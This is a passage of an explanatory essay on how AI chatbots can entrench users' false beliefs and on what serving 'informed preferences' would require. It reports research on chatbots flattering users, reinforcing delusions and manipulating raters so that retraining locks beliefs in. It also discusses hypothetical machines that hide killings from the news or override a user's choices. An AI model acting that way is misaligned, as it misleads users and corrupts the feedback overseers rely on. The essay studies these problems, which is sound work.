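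| How the chatbot chose sequences | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random, following the true rule | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| However it liked (ordinary GPT-5.1) | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

The ordinary chatbot had much the same effect as the one instructed to confirm guesses. Confidence differed by about 30 points between participants whose guesses the chatbot confirmed and those whose guesses it contradicted, mostly because contradiction lowered confidence. Confirmation raised it only modestly. The difference between these two groups in finding the rule could be due to chance (p = 0.143). The random group's large drop in confidence is also less certain, because 16.1% of that group gave no final rating, compared with 1.8%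 of those whose guesses the chatbot confirmed. Participants had only just formed their guesses and had little at stake, so a belief about medicine might respond differently.

People care about whether they were right in a quarrel. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied how people judge this in three experiments with 2,405 people, reported in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. In two of them, participants imagined being someone whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns.

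On a seven-point scale, people who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot in the live conversations were 1.04 points surer that they had been right than people who had talked to the critical one. They were also 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In the two imagined cases, the supportive reply left people 2.04 and 1.53 points surer that they were right than the critical one did. Telling participants that a reply came from an AI and not a person made them trust it less, but didn't significantly change its effect on their judgement.

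These experiments had no neutral comparison, so some of the difference may come from criticism making people less sure. The researchers had found that people often took neutral replies as agreement. Nobody established who was at fault in the real conflicts, so some participants may have been right to become more certain.

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 participants each make ten decisions from a set of 30, which included investing money, forecasting the stock market and sharing money with someone else. For each decision, participants said which way they were leaning, then talked to a chatbot before choosing, except for one group who never talked to a chatbot. The chatbot offered 63% more arguments for a participant's leaning than against it.

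Even so, people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together after talking to the chatbot than without it. On questions with a correct answer, accuracy rose by 0.12 standard deviations. Of 249 researchers surveyed beforehand or separately from the experiment, 82.3% predicted that the chatbot would push the groups apart. When Conlon and Schwardmann instructed the chatbot to be more sycophantic, it brought the groups together less, but it didn't leave them significantly further apart than no conversation did.

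Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect some flattery, allow for it, and learn from the remaining information, much like the warned user in the simulation. This may work less well for a belief held for years than for an initial leaning on an unfamiliar task. The result is also an average, which could hide a minority who became more extreme.

Both studies found that people who talked to a more sycophantic chatbot stayed closer to their original view than people who talked to a less sycophantic one. Only Conlon and Schwardmann tested whether an ordinary chatbot is worse than none, and on average it wasn't. Experiments on political attitudes gave similar results. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people. According to Conlon and Schwardmann, standard models had no effect on attitudes in those experiments, while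 explicitly sycophantic or anti-sycophantic ones sometimes did.

### Reports of delusions

Averages from short experiments reveal little about the rare users who become deluded over weeks of conversation. Chandra and colleagues describe Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, who came to believe he was trapped in a false universe. He eventually suspected his chatbot was flattering him, but the delusion continued. The Human Line Project, a support group, has documented almost 300 cases of people who became convinced of outlandish beliefs after long chatbot conversations. That number can't be turned into a rate, because nobody knows how many similar cases went unreported or how many of these people would have become deluded anyway.

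Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, analysed 390,447 messages from 19 people's conversations with chatbots. They found these people through the support group and media contacts. Using a language model, they labelled 15.3% of the users' messages and 28.6% of the chatbots' messages as endorsing a delusion. They then estimated how much each such message raised the odds of another one later.

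A delusional message from a user strongly affected the chatbot, but the effect halved in less than half a chatbot turn. A delusional message from the chatbot had a weaker but longer-lasting effect on the user, at its strongest multiplying the odds that the user would endorse a delusion by about 3.5. Over a whole conversation, the largest influence was the effect of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones. So starting a new conversation might help, unless the chatbot's memory brings the old messages back.

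A statistical model that left out the chatbot's influence on the user fitted the messages significantly worse. The chatbot's messages therefore help predict what the user writes next, but they may not cause it, since something else, such as a sleepless night, could affect both. An experiment could test whether they do, but the researchers consider it unethical. Many of the participants had joined the support group because they felt that chatbots had harmed them, so the data can't show how often a chatbot talks someone out of a delusion.

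### Fears that nobody tests

A system can also protect a false belief without saying anything, by helping a person avoid what she wrongly fears. *How does social learning affect stable false beliefs?* (Budiono, Hartley and Gureckis, 2024) studies *learning traps*, false beliefs that discourage people from trying the things that would correct them. For example, someone who has one bad meal at an Indonesian restaurant may avoid all Indonesian restaurants, and so never find one she would love.

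The elf game from earlier shows how an assistant can keep someone believing something false. Suppose the ground is stable, but the player is 80% sure that it is slippery. The elf never falls on stable ground, but on slippery ground it would have a one-in-three chance of falling each time it crossed an edge. Watching five safe crossings would lower her belief to 34%, and ten would lower it to 6%. If the assistant has learned from her feedback that she dislikes edges, it always takes the detour, so she stays at 80%. She is then surer of the falsehood than if she had watched the crossings, although nobody has confirmed it. If she credits the detours for the elf's safety, she may become surer still. Her next round of feedback will again favour detours, which will seem to confirm the learned reward.

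Budiono and colleagues used a game about bees to test how people get into and out of such traps. Players saw 16 kinds of bee, one at a time, and chose whether to approach each one. They earned 1 point for approaching a friendly bee and lost 5 for approaching a dangerous one. If they avoided a bee, their score stayed the same, but they learned nothing about it. The 4 dangerous kinds were those that had both of two particular features, such as spots and antennae.

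About 40% of players settled on avoiding every bee with one of the two features. This rule seems to work because they never get stung. But they also avoid four friendly kinds, so they earn 8 points for every 16 bees instead of a possible 12. Fewer than 20% of players found the correct rule. More practice alone didn't significantly reduce the number of players stuck on the one-feature rule.

The researchers then let trapped players watch a partner's choices, but not the results. When the partner was a program that followed the correct rule, a third of trapped players learned it, compared with none of those who practised alone. When players could also read the partner's rule in words, about 80% learned it. A partner with a different wrong rule helped less, even though it approached some of the friendly bees that the player avoided. Fewer than 10% of trapped players learned the correct rule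 by watching such a partner, and just over 25% did when they could also read its rule. An earlier version with human partners found no significant effect, but only 15 of its trapped players had a partner who could have helped them.

These results suggest that an assistant that knows the ground is stable should explain this to the player, not just walk along the edge and leave the player to infer it. The groups were small, with 19 to 32 people in each comparison with programmed partners, and no AI assistant was involved. The players had also learned their false beliefs within the game, and a lifelong fear may be harder to change.

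### From one user to the next model

A chatbot can strengthen a user's belief during a conversation without any change to the underlying model. Retraining can spread that belief to people who have never held it. Some raters may reward agreement with a mistake because an earlier version of the model persuaded them of it.

In the earlier example, 58% of strangers chose the answer that endorsed antibiotics, and training on their ratings raised the model's rate of agreement from 30% to 37%. If beliefs stay the same, a second round raises the rate to 45%. But if the first model has persuaded more people, so that 65% of raters now choose that answer, the second round raises it to 52%. The extra 7 points come entirely from people the first model misled.

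Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, analyse what happens when a system can change the person who scores it. In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob initially scores seeing the theories at −100 points, but seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores it at +100. If Bob scores each step by his preferences at the time, the system loses 100 points on the first step and gains 100 on every later one. Over ten steps it collects 800 points, so training favours converting him.

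Developers could instead learn Bob's reward function once and keep it fixed. If they do this before he is converted, the system does not convert him. If they do it afterwards, the system keeps showing him conspiracy theories, and would draw him back in if he began to doubt them. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Asking Bob again later may not help, because he would sincerely ask for more conspiracy theories.

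A system that looks only one step ahead has no reason to convert Bob, because the first step loses points. But it may favour clickbait, which scores well at once and loses the user's trust later. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find that each either allows unwanted influence or is too cautious to be useful. For instance, if the system could do only what every version of Bob would prefer to having no system, it could do nothing, because the two versions disagree completely. The paper is theoretical, and its numbers show that such incentives can exist, but not how common they are.

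*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) models the same loop for a whole population. Each person in a group keeps taking new measurements to estimate the same number. An AI combines their estimates and reports the result to everyone. People treat the report as independent evidence, although it includes their own earlier estimates, so they count the same evidence twice. The AI then learns from their revised estimates, and the double-counting continues.

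Let λ₁ be the weight that the AI gives each person's estimate, λ₂ the weight that each person gives the AI's report, and N − 1 the number of people. Each trip round the loop multiplies the recycled confidence by

(N − 1) λ₁ λ₂

The group eventually finds the right value if the number of people times the two trust weights is at most 1, but becomes certain of a wrong value if the product is higher. With 100 people and both weights at 0.1, the product is exactly 1, so slightly more trust would lead the group to a wrong value. At a product of 1.1, recycled confidence grows about 117-fold in 50 trips around the loop and outweighs the new measurements.

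In this theorem, "wrong" means only that the final estimate isn't exactly right. It could still be very close, especially if many people took good measurements early on. The theorem shows that the group stops correcting itself, but not that its final belief is far off. Qiu and colleagues also note that people tend to trust each member less in larger groups, which would keep the product down.

The researchers then simulated the loop with 100 copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1 Nano. Each copy held an opinion on a topic from a Reddit debate forum, and another copy acted as an authority that reported a summary of everyone's views back to them. On all four topics, opinions converged near one extreme. The topics were mostly matters of opinion rather than fact, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. The copies also had instructions on how far to trust the authority,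 which real users don't have.

Qiu and colleagues analysed about 838,000 conversations that real users had with ChatGPT over a year. They measured the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages, on the theory that a feedback loop would reduce it. On their main measure, variety fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. The trend turned downwards at each of the three dates when a new version replaced an old one. Among the most active 1% of users, updates appeared to reduce variety on all six measures, but only two of the effects were statistically significant.

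The researchers call this evidence preliminary, because something else may have changed on those dates. A drop in variety also doesn't imply more false beliefs, since variety would also drop if users were converging on the truth.

Whether retraining strengthens the loop also depends on how people rate sycophantic answers. Cheng and colleagues found that participants rated the sycophantic replies 9–15% higher in quality and were 13% more willing to use the chatbot again. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people found an already sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable when it was made more sycophantic. Users may like agreement only up to a point, beyond which their ratings would stop pushing models towards sycophancy.

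None of these studies traces a false belief from a chatbot to a user, then through the user's ratings to a later model. The GPT-4o update came closest, but OpenAI did not report whether users' beliefs had changed. Qiu and colleagues suggest randomised trials, for example with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers for only some users. Outside researchers could use such an extension to measure changes in belief, but they would need a developer's help to test the effect of training a model on those users' ratings.

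## Wants that depend on a false belief

In the cases so far, correcting a false belief changes how a person pursues a goal but not the goal itself. The patient with a cold wants to recover whether or not she thinks antibiotics will help. Other wants depend on the false belief. A woman who sends money every month to a sweetheart invented by a fraudster wants him to be happy, but he doesn't exist. A machine that tries to serve her informed preference has to work out what would remain of that want if she knew the truth.

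### Petrol taken for gin

The philosopher Bernard Williams, in *Internal and external reasons* (1981), describes a man who wants a gin and tonic and believes that a bottle of petrol contains gin. Williams concludes that the man has no reason to mix the liquid with tonic and drink it, although he thinks he has one. The false belief would explain why he drank it, and he would be acting rationally given that belief, but the petrol wouldn't give him what he wants.

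Williams generalises this into the rule that a want gives someone no reason to act if it exists only because of a false belief, or if the person wrongly thinks the act would satisfy it. The petrol case fits either condition, depending on how we describe the want. The man's wish to drink what is in this bottle exists only because he thinks it is gin. His wish for gin doesn't depend on a mistake, but drinking from this bottle won't satisfy it. Either way, a bartender should warn him and pour him some gin.

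How the want is described matters more in the case of the invented sweetheart. If the woman sending him money wants this particular man to be happy, that want can't be satisfied because he doesn't exist, and learning of the fraud will probably end it. If she wants companionship, she will still want it after learning of the fraud, and a machine could help her meet people. A reward function learned only from her bank transfers would reward paying the fraudster in both cases.

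Williams also points out that thinking can remove a want without correcting any belief the person could have stated. For example, someone may stop wanting to live abroad after picturing an ordinary Tuesday there in detail.

### The argument for informed preferences

The economist Harsanyi, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, separates a person's *actual preferences*, which appear in what he says and chooses, from the *informed preferences* he would have if he knew all the relevant facts and made full use of them. His example is Ron, who has pneumonia. Medicine A is the best treatment, but Ron thinks it is medicine B, which wouldn't work. Ron's actual preference is for B and his informed preference is for A. Harsanyi thinks that Ron's informed preferences define his interests, and his argument has roughly four steps:

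1. People want things to be true, and not only to believe that they are true. Someone who wants to be loved wouldn't settle for a perfect illusion of love.
2. When people form a preference by reasoning, they rely on factual assumptions. Someone choosing between two concerts assumes things about the music, the price and the journey.
3. If those assumptions are false, getting what she chose may not give her what she chose it for.
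4. Nobody else has good grounds for putting their own values in place of hers, so a correction should change the facts she relies on and keep her values.

People who think only experiences matter reject the first step, because they consider a perfect illusion of love as good as real love. The philosopher Tim Scanlon rejects the fourth, because he thinks things such as friendship are good for people whether or not they want them. Harsanyi replies that friendship would have no value in itself for solitary creatures who couldn't enjoy company.

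Williams supports the fourth step with the story of Owen Wingrave, whose family insists that he should join the army because his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life. Williams sees no way for the family's claim to be true if no sound reasoning from what Owen already cares about would lead him to enlist. An informed preference therefore has to start from the person's own motives, even when someone else's seem good.

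Harsanyi also leaves out what he calls spurious preferences, such as a compulsion to wash one's hands all day or a taste someone has talked himself into because it is fashionable.

The philosopher Richard Brandt proposed a different test. A person repeatedly pictures, as vividly as possible, what would follow from satisfying a desire and from leaving it unsatisfied. Brandt counts the desire as rational if it survives this process, which he calls *cognitive psychotherapy*. Harsanyi objects that a drug addict's craving may survive it even though he has concluded that he would be better off without the drug. A machine that used Brandt's test would then keep supplying him with the drug, while one that used Harsanyi's would help him quit.

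In *Moral Realism* (1986), Railton imagines a person A and A+, a version of A with complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his surroundings. For Railton, A's interests are what A+ would want A to want if A+ were in A's position. This advice differs from what A+ wants for himself. For instance, A+ has no use for further information, but he may think A badly needs some.

Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated but can't tell from how he feels, and milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus knows this and knows how unpleasant Lonnie would find clear liquids, but would still want him to drink them.

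### Objections to full information

Lonnie needs to learn only one fact about milk, but Railton's standard requires complete knowledge, including what each possible life would be like to live. Several philosophers doubt that anyone could have such knowledge. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) recalls an example he used in 1994, in which an advisor has to compare all of a person's possible first kisses. After the first few, the advisor can no longer experience a kiss as someone who has never kissed anyone would.

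Gwern's *Against utilitarianism*, a post on LessWrong, reconstructs Sobel's argument. An advisor who lives the possible lives one after another carries the memory of each life into the next. An advisor who forgets each life before starting another avoids that, but may judge the same life differently at different times. Gwern replies that the argument works only if the advisor must never make a mistake, that no way of making moral judgements could meet that demand, and that a rough ranking would still be useful.

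Connie Rosati objects that what an informed self wants for a person may not matter to that person. Norlin (1995), in a review of her paper, gives the example of someone who freely points out her friends' faults. Her informed self needs empathy to grasp how much this hurts them, but she may lack that empathy herself. The informed self wants her to stop, but she may care no more about that than a person who hates chocolate cares what an imaginary chocolate-loving self would order. Rosati also doubts that one informed self could fully appreciate both a life of sympathy and a life of stubborn insensitivity. Anyone who could might lack the settled character needed to prefer either.

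Beaulieu replies in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* that a person's ideals are among her motives. If the blunt friend already wishes she were kinder, the advisor's view connects with something she cares about. The reply doesn't apply to someone who has no such wish.

Harsanyi has a reply for cases where learning changes a person's tastes. Suppose a man dislikes caviar but would love it after training his palate. His informed preference is to eat caviar only if his palate is trained, so a machine planning his dinner tonight should leave it out.

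Requiring the person to have less information avoids most of these objections. Norlin observes that Rosati's arguments apply to knowing everything, not to knowing what the person is capable of knowing. Williams requires only that the person have no relevant false beliefs. The patient with a cold would still be the same person after reading a leaflet about viruses.

Railton suggests that small corrections might also add up to full information, since people can often say how one new fact would change a want. He admits that this works only if the order of the corrections doesn't matter, which he calls "a big 'if'". Even one correction can have unintended effects. If the leaflet describes a rare and frightening reaction to antibiotics, the patient may refuse them next year when she has a bacterial infection. Railton compares this to an instrument that disturbs what it measures.

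David Enoch asks why wants should need correcting. According to Sobel, Enoch compares the informed self to a watch. Charging a watch's battery makes sense because the time doesn't depend on what the watch reads. If the watch reading 3 o'clock made it 3 o'clock, the watch would be right even with a flat battery. Likewise, if wanting something makes it good for a person, it isn't obvious how her wants could be mistaken.

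Sobel answers that someone who wants a thing because she has the wrong idea of it doesn't want the thing as it is. A woman who longs to marry her high-school sweetheart, without knowing that they are incompatible, wants a marriage that isn't available. She needs accurate information for her desire to be about the real option. This reason for requiring information doesn't assume that anything is good apart from what people want.

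The petrol case can't settle this disagreement, because the drinker's basic want never changes. As Sobel notes, the drinker is wrong only about how to get gin. Donald Hubin's rival theory uses only what people actually want for its own sake and the true facts about how to get it, and it handles this case as well as Harsanyi's theory does. The theories have more trouble when the false belief is part of the basic want.

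### Values that refer to ghosts

*The Pointers Problem* (Wentworth, 2020), a post about AI alignment, gives the example of someone who values the happiness of ghosts. She wants the ghosts to actually be happy, rather than just wanting to think they are, but ghosts don't exist.

Wentworth describes a person's picture of the world as a set of variables, such as whether a friend is happy or how many trees are in the park. The person can't observe most of these variables directly and has to infer them from what she sees and hears. Her values are a function of these variables. Here, x is a possible state of the world in her picture, u is how much she values that state, and P is her belief about what will follow from an action.

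For the patient with a cold, x includes whether she is well on Friday. The machine's model includes that variable too, so the machine can keep her u and replace her P with its own. It lowers her estimated chance of recovery with tablets from 90% to 60%, and rest becomes the better choice. For the woman who cares about ghosts, x includes how happy the ghosts are. The machine's model has no ghosts, so the machine has no value for their happiness to put into u. Entering zero would mean that the ghosts exist and feel nothing, which the model doesn't imply.

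The *pointers problem* is to find which real things, if any, correspond to the variables in a person's model of the world. According to Wentworth, a machine that uses the person's model may make wrong predictions, but if it uses its own model, her values may not be defined.

Satisfying the ghost-lover's own estimate of u would avoid the dilemma but give her the wrong thing. Wentworth imagines a machine that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. The person ranks worlds low when mass graves appear in the news, but doesn't notice killings that go unreported. The machine therefore learns to keep killings out of the news. Similarly, a machine could satisfy the ghost-lover's estimate by faking cheerful knocking.

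Many variables do have counterparts. Trees form a pattern that an alien could recognise, because examining one tree helps to predict the next. Other concepts fit less neatly, such as depression, which some psychologists think is a group of problems that keep one another going, like poor sleep and low mood, rather than a single hidden cause. A machine whose model contained only the separate problems could still help someone who wants to be free of depression. She might judge that the machine, like a good psychiatrist, tracks her condition better than she does. The ghosts are different because they don't exist, so no one can track them better than she does.

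### The ancestors' spirits

One reply is that the ghosts don't matter. If ghosts don't exist, none are unhappy, and the machine can pursue everything else she values. That seems right for somebody who occasionally lights a candle for a ghost.

It is less convincing when much of a person's life depends on the belief. Suppose a woman believes that her ancestors' spirits watch over the family. She makes offerings to them every month, is honest because they would be ashamed of a liar, and has turned down a good job because it would have taken her away from their graves. Assume there are no spirits. If she became convinced of this, she could respond in at least four ways.

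| Her response | Honesty | Offerings | The distant job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up everything she justified by the spirits | Loses her reason for it | Stops | Takes it |
| Keeps the same values without that justification | Stays honest | Continues | Turns it down |
| Treats "pleasing the ancestors" as honouring their memory | Stays honest | Continues, or funds a scholarship in their name | Probably turns it down |
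| Keeps most of it and revises what the belief had distorted | Stays honest | Perhaps continues | Takes it |

None of these responses is a factual error, since she knows the truth about the spirits in all four rows. We can therefore use Harsanyi's and Railton's standards to choose between the responses only if her other values favor one over another.

Often they will. Most honest people have several reasons for being honest, and she would presumably still love her children. A value can also outlast its original reason. Harsanyi describes an engineering student who learns mathematics because it is useful and comes to enjoy it for itself. After thirty years, the monthly offerings may have become something she values in their own right.

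To predict whether she would still want to make offerings if she stopped believing in the spirits, a machine would need to know how much of the offerings' value to her depends on that belief. Suppose an evening of offerings is worth 10 points to her, minus 2 for the money and effort it takes. If 7 of the 10 points come from pleasing the spirits, 2 from seeing her family and 1 from the scent of the incense, the evening would still be worth a net 1 point without the belief. If 9 points come from pleasing the spirits and 1 from seeing her family, it would be worth a net −1. While she holds the belief, she gains 8 points in both cases, so the machine couldn't tell them apart by watching her. These sources of value may not be separable either, since her family may gather only because they believe that the spirits are present.

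The reply that most values don't depend on the discarded belief is therefore a good answer to the fear that she would have nothing left to want. But it leaves open what the machine should do about the wants that do depend on it, such as the job and the offerings.

### Answers that a person has not worked out

The cooperative game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, like many other methods, assumes that the human knows her own reward function, but she may not. People may instead have several partial pictures of what they want, each of which gives clear answers in familiar situations but may conflict with the others in unfamiliar ones.

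Suppose a machine asks a man what he really wants, and he says he is sure it is money. If he knows his true reward, the machine should make him as rich as it can. But if his answer comes from a picture of his wants that works for ordinary choices about jobs and prices, the machine should test that picture in an unfamiliar situation. It could ask how he would feel about having a fortune if there were nothing to buy and everyone despised him, and he would probably say that this wasn't what he meant.

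On this view, the man and the machine would have to construct the true reward from his partial pictures rather than find it already in his head, and there might be more than one reasonable way to do so. The woman with the offerings has never had to decide whether they are for the dead or for the family, because she has always believed they served both. Her decision could depend on whether she first hears the news from a scornful colleague or from a cousin who stopped believing years ago but still lights the incense.

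Railton accepts that A+ may find several sets of wants equally good, and that the person's good is then plural. The true reward would then rank some outcomes and leave others unranked. It would still rule out some outcomes, since no reasonable set of the drinker's wants includes drinking petrol, and none of the man's includes a fortune that leaves him despised and with nothing to buy. A machine could act where all the reasonable sets agree and leave other choices to the person.

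### Four policies for a machine

A designer could have the machine serve the want as the person holds it, pursue the person's goal using its own model of the world, inform the person and ask what they want, or act on what it predicts the person would want if informed. A third case helps distinguish these policies. A widower feeds a robin in his garden, mistakenly believing it is the one he and his wife used to feed. The belief comforts him and harms nobody.

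| Policy | Antibiotics for a cold | Offerings to the spirits | The widower's robin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serve the want as held | Orders the tablets | Buys the incense | Buys seed, and says it is the same bird if he wants to hear that |
| Pursue the goal using the machine's model | Arranges for her to rest | Has no goal to pursue | Stops buying seed, because the old robin is dead |
| Inform and ask | Explains, and usually she rests | Challenges her faith | Tells him, and the comfort may go |
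| Act on the predicted informed preference | Arranges for her to rest | Depends on which response it predicts | Buys seed and doesn't raise the subject |

In the antibiotics case, the tablets are actually worth 5 points to the patient and rest is worth 6. She chooses tablets 88% of the time based on her own belief, so a machine that serves the want she already has gives her an average of 5.12 points. If the machine explains the facts and she accepts them, she chooses tablets 27% of the time and averages 5.73. The two policies that decide for her give her 6 if the machine is right.

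The spirits case is harder for all four. Serving the want as she holds it seems respectful when the machine buys a little incense. But a machine that tried hard to make the ancestors happy, based on her beliefs about what pleases them, might spend her savings on offerings. If the machine instead uses its own model, in which the spirits don't exist, it has no goal, and it may substitute one that it can measure, such as how happy she thinks the spirits are.

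Informing her is also different from explaining a clinical trial. The machine has no experiment on spirits to show her, and how it raises the subject could influence which of the four responses she has. It can learn a lot without disputing her belief, by asking what the offerings mean to her or what she would cut if money were short.

Suppose the machine predicts a 60% chance that an informed version of her would still gain 1 point from each evening of offerings, and a 40% chance that she would lose 1. Continuing is worth 0.2 points an evening on average. If the machine could find out which is true, she would continue only if she gained from it, and the average would rise to 0.6. Finding out is therefore worth at most 0.4 points an evening, and she might well think that too little to justify having a household assistant question her faith.

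The robin example shows why pursuing a goal literally can be worse than doing what the person asked. The widower would surely rather feed another robin than none. Whether he would want to know the truth is a separate question, which Railton's version of the standard at least lets us address, because A+ knows which bird it is and can consider whether A would be better off not knowing.

Harsanyi thinks that a person's informed preferences should decide how much pleasure from a false belief counts. He expects them to give it less weight than other pleasure, and to treat being mistaken as undesirable except in special conditions. Suppose the belief gives the widower 10 points of comfort, and he would get 6 from feeding the robin if he knew the truth. If his informed preferences count the comfort at 70%, it is worth 7 points and the machine should leave him alone. If they count it at 50%, it is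 worth 5 and the machine should tell him the truth.

Nobody can observe that percentage, and the machine can't ask him about it without revealing the secret. It could have asked him earlier, in general terms, whether he wants to hear unwelcome facts that make no practical difference. If he asks directly whether this is the same robin, saying yes would be sycophancy, even if it comforted him.

### When the machine is mistaken

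Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* applies the idea of acting on predicted informed preferences on a large scale. It describes a future superintelligence that would do roughly what people would want it to do if they knew everything it knew, thought as fast as it did and understood themselves perfectly. The superintelligence would act only to the extent that most people, changed in this way, would want the same things. One difficulty is that some of what it takes for knowledge may be false.

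Harsanyi sees the same difficulty in ordinary life. Nobody has direct access to the correct facts, so anyone who works out another person's informed preferences has to use the best information they have, which may contain errors. Two advisors with different information will attribute different informed preferences to the same person. If she uses her own best information, she will find that her informed preferences match the ones she already has, just as the patient thinks that an informed version of herself would take the tablets.

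Suppose the patient might have a bacterial infection instead of a cold, which would make her belief about the tablets true. The tablets would then be worth 8 points, and rest would still be worth 6. If the chance of a bacterial infection is q, the tablets are worth 5 + 3q on average. A machine that withholds them helps her only if q is below one third.

Asking also gives the patient a chance to correct the machine. Suppose 10% of the patients who ask for tablets have a bacterial infection, and their doctors have told them but not the machine. If the machine makes everyone rest, the patients average 6 points. If it explains about colds and lets them choose, the 10% take the tablets and get 8 points. If everyone else accepts the explanation and rests, the average is 6.2.

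Some people with colds won't believe the explanation, so they will take the tablets and lose a point. If more than about 22% of people with colds do this, the average falls below 6 and deciding for everyone scores higher. This comparison counts only recovery and the burden of the tablets. Anyone who also values a patient's interest in making her own medical decisions will accept a higher rate of disbelief.

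Shemmer (2011) argues in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* that a person's informed self can't reasonably want her to want something unless she could come to want it rationally. What it can want for her is therefore limited by the information it could reliably convey. If he is right, there is a further reason for a machine to explain its recommendation in terms the patient could follow, because a machine that can't do so has less claim to be acting on her informed preference. *Well-Being, Autonomy, and the Horizon Problem* describes a related tension. A theory that gives final authority to a person's own outlook can't easily let somebody else sort her sound attitudes from her flawed ones.

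Harsanyi distinguishes two kinds of paternalism, using force and refusing to help. He thinks force is justified only to prevent utterly intolerable damage to the person or serious damage to bystanders, while refusing to help is usually permissible. For example, he has no duty to buy an alcoholic another drink, but he has no right to forcibly stop the alcoholic from drinking. By that rule, an assistant may decline to order the patient's antibiotics but shouldn't block her from ordering them herself. If the assistant controls every order in the house, though, declining has the same effect as blocking her.

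The machine can also be wrong about the goal. Williams considers someone who needs medicine and persistently denies any interest in his health. We tend to assume that he must want to be well at some level, and Williams thinks we are usually entitled to, because we seldom know that a person lacks such a want. But if the man would still be indifferent after learning the facts and thinking carefully, Williams would say that he has no reason of his own to take the medicine. A machine that gave it to him anyway would be acting on someone else's idea of what is good for him.

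If the glass of petrol is already at the drinker's lips, the bartender has no time to tell him what is in it and ask whether he still wants it. Knocking the glass away is using force, but the petrol would do severe damage, which the drinker almost certainly wants to avoid. If the glass turns out to have held gin, the bartender should apologize and replace the drink.
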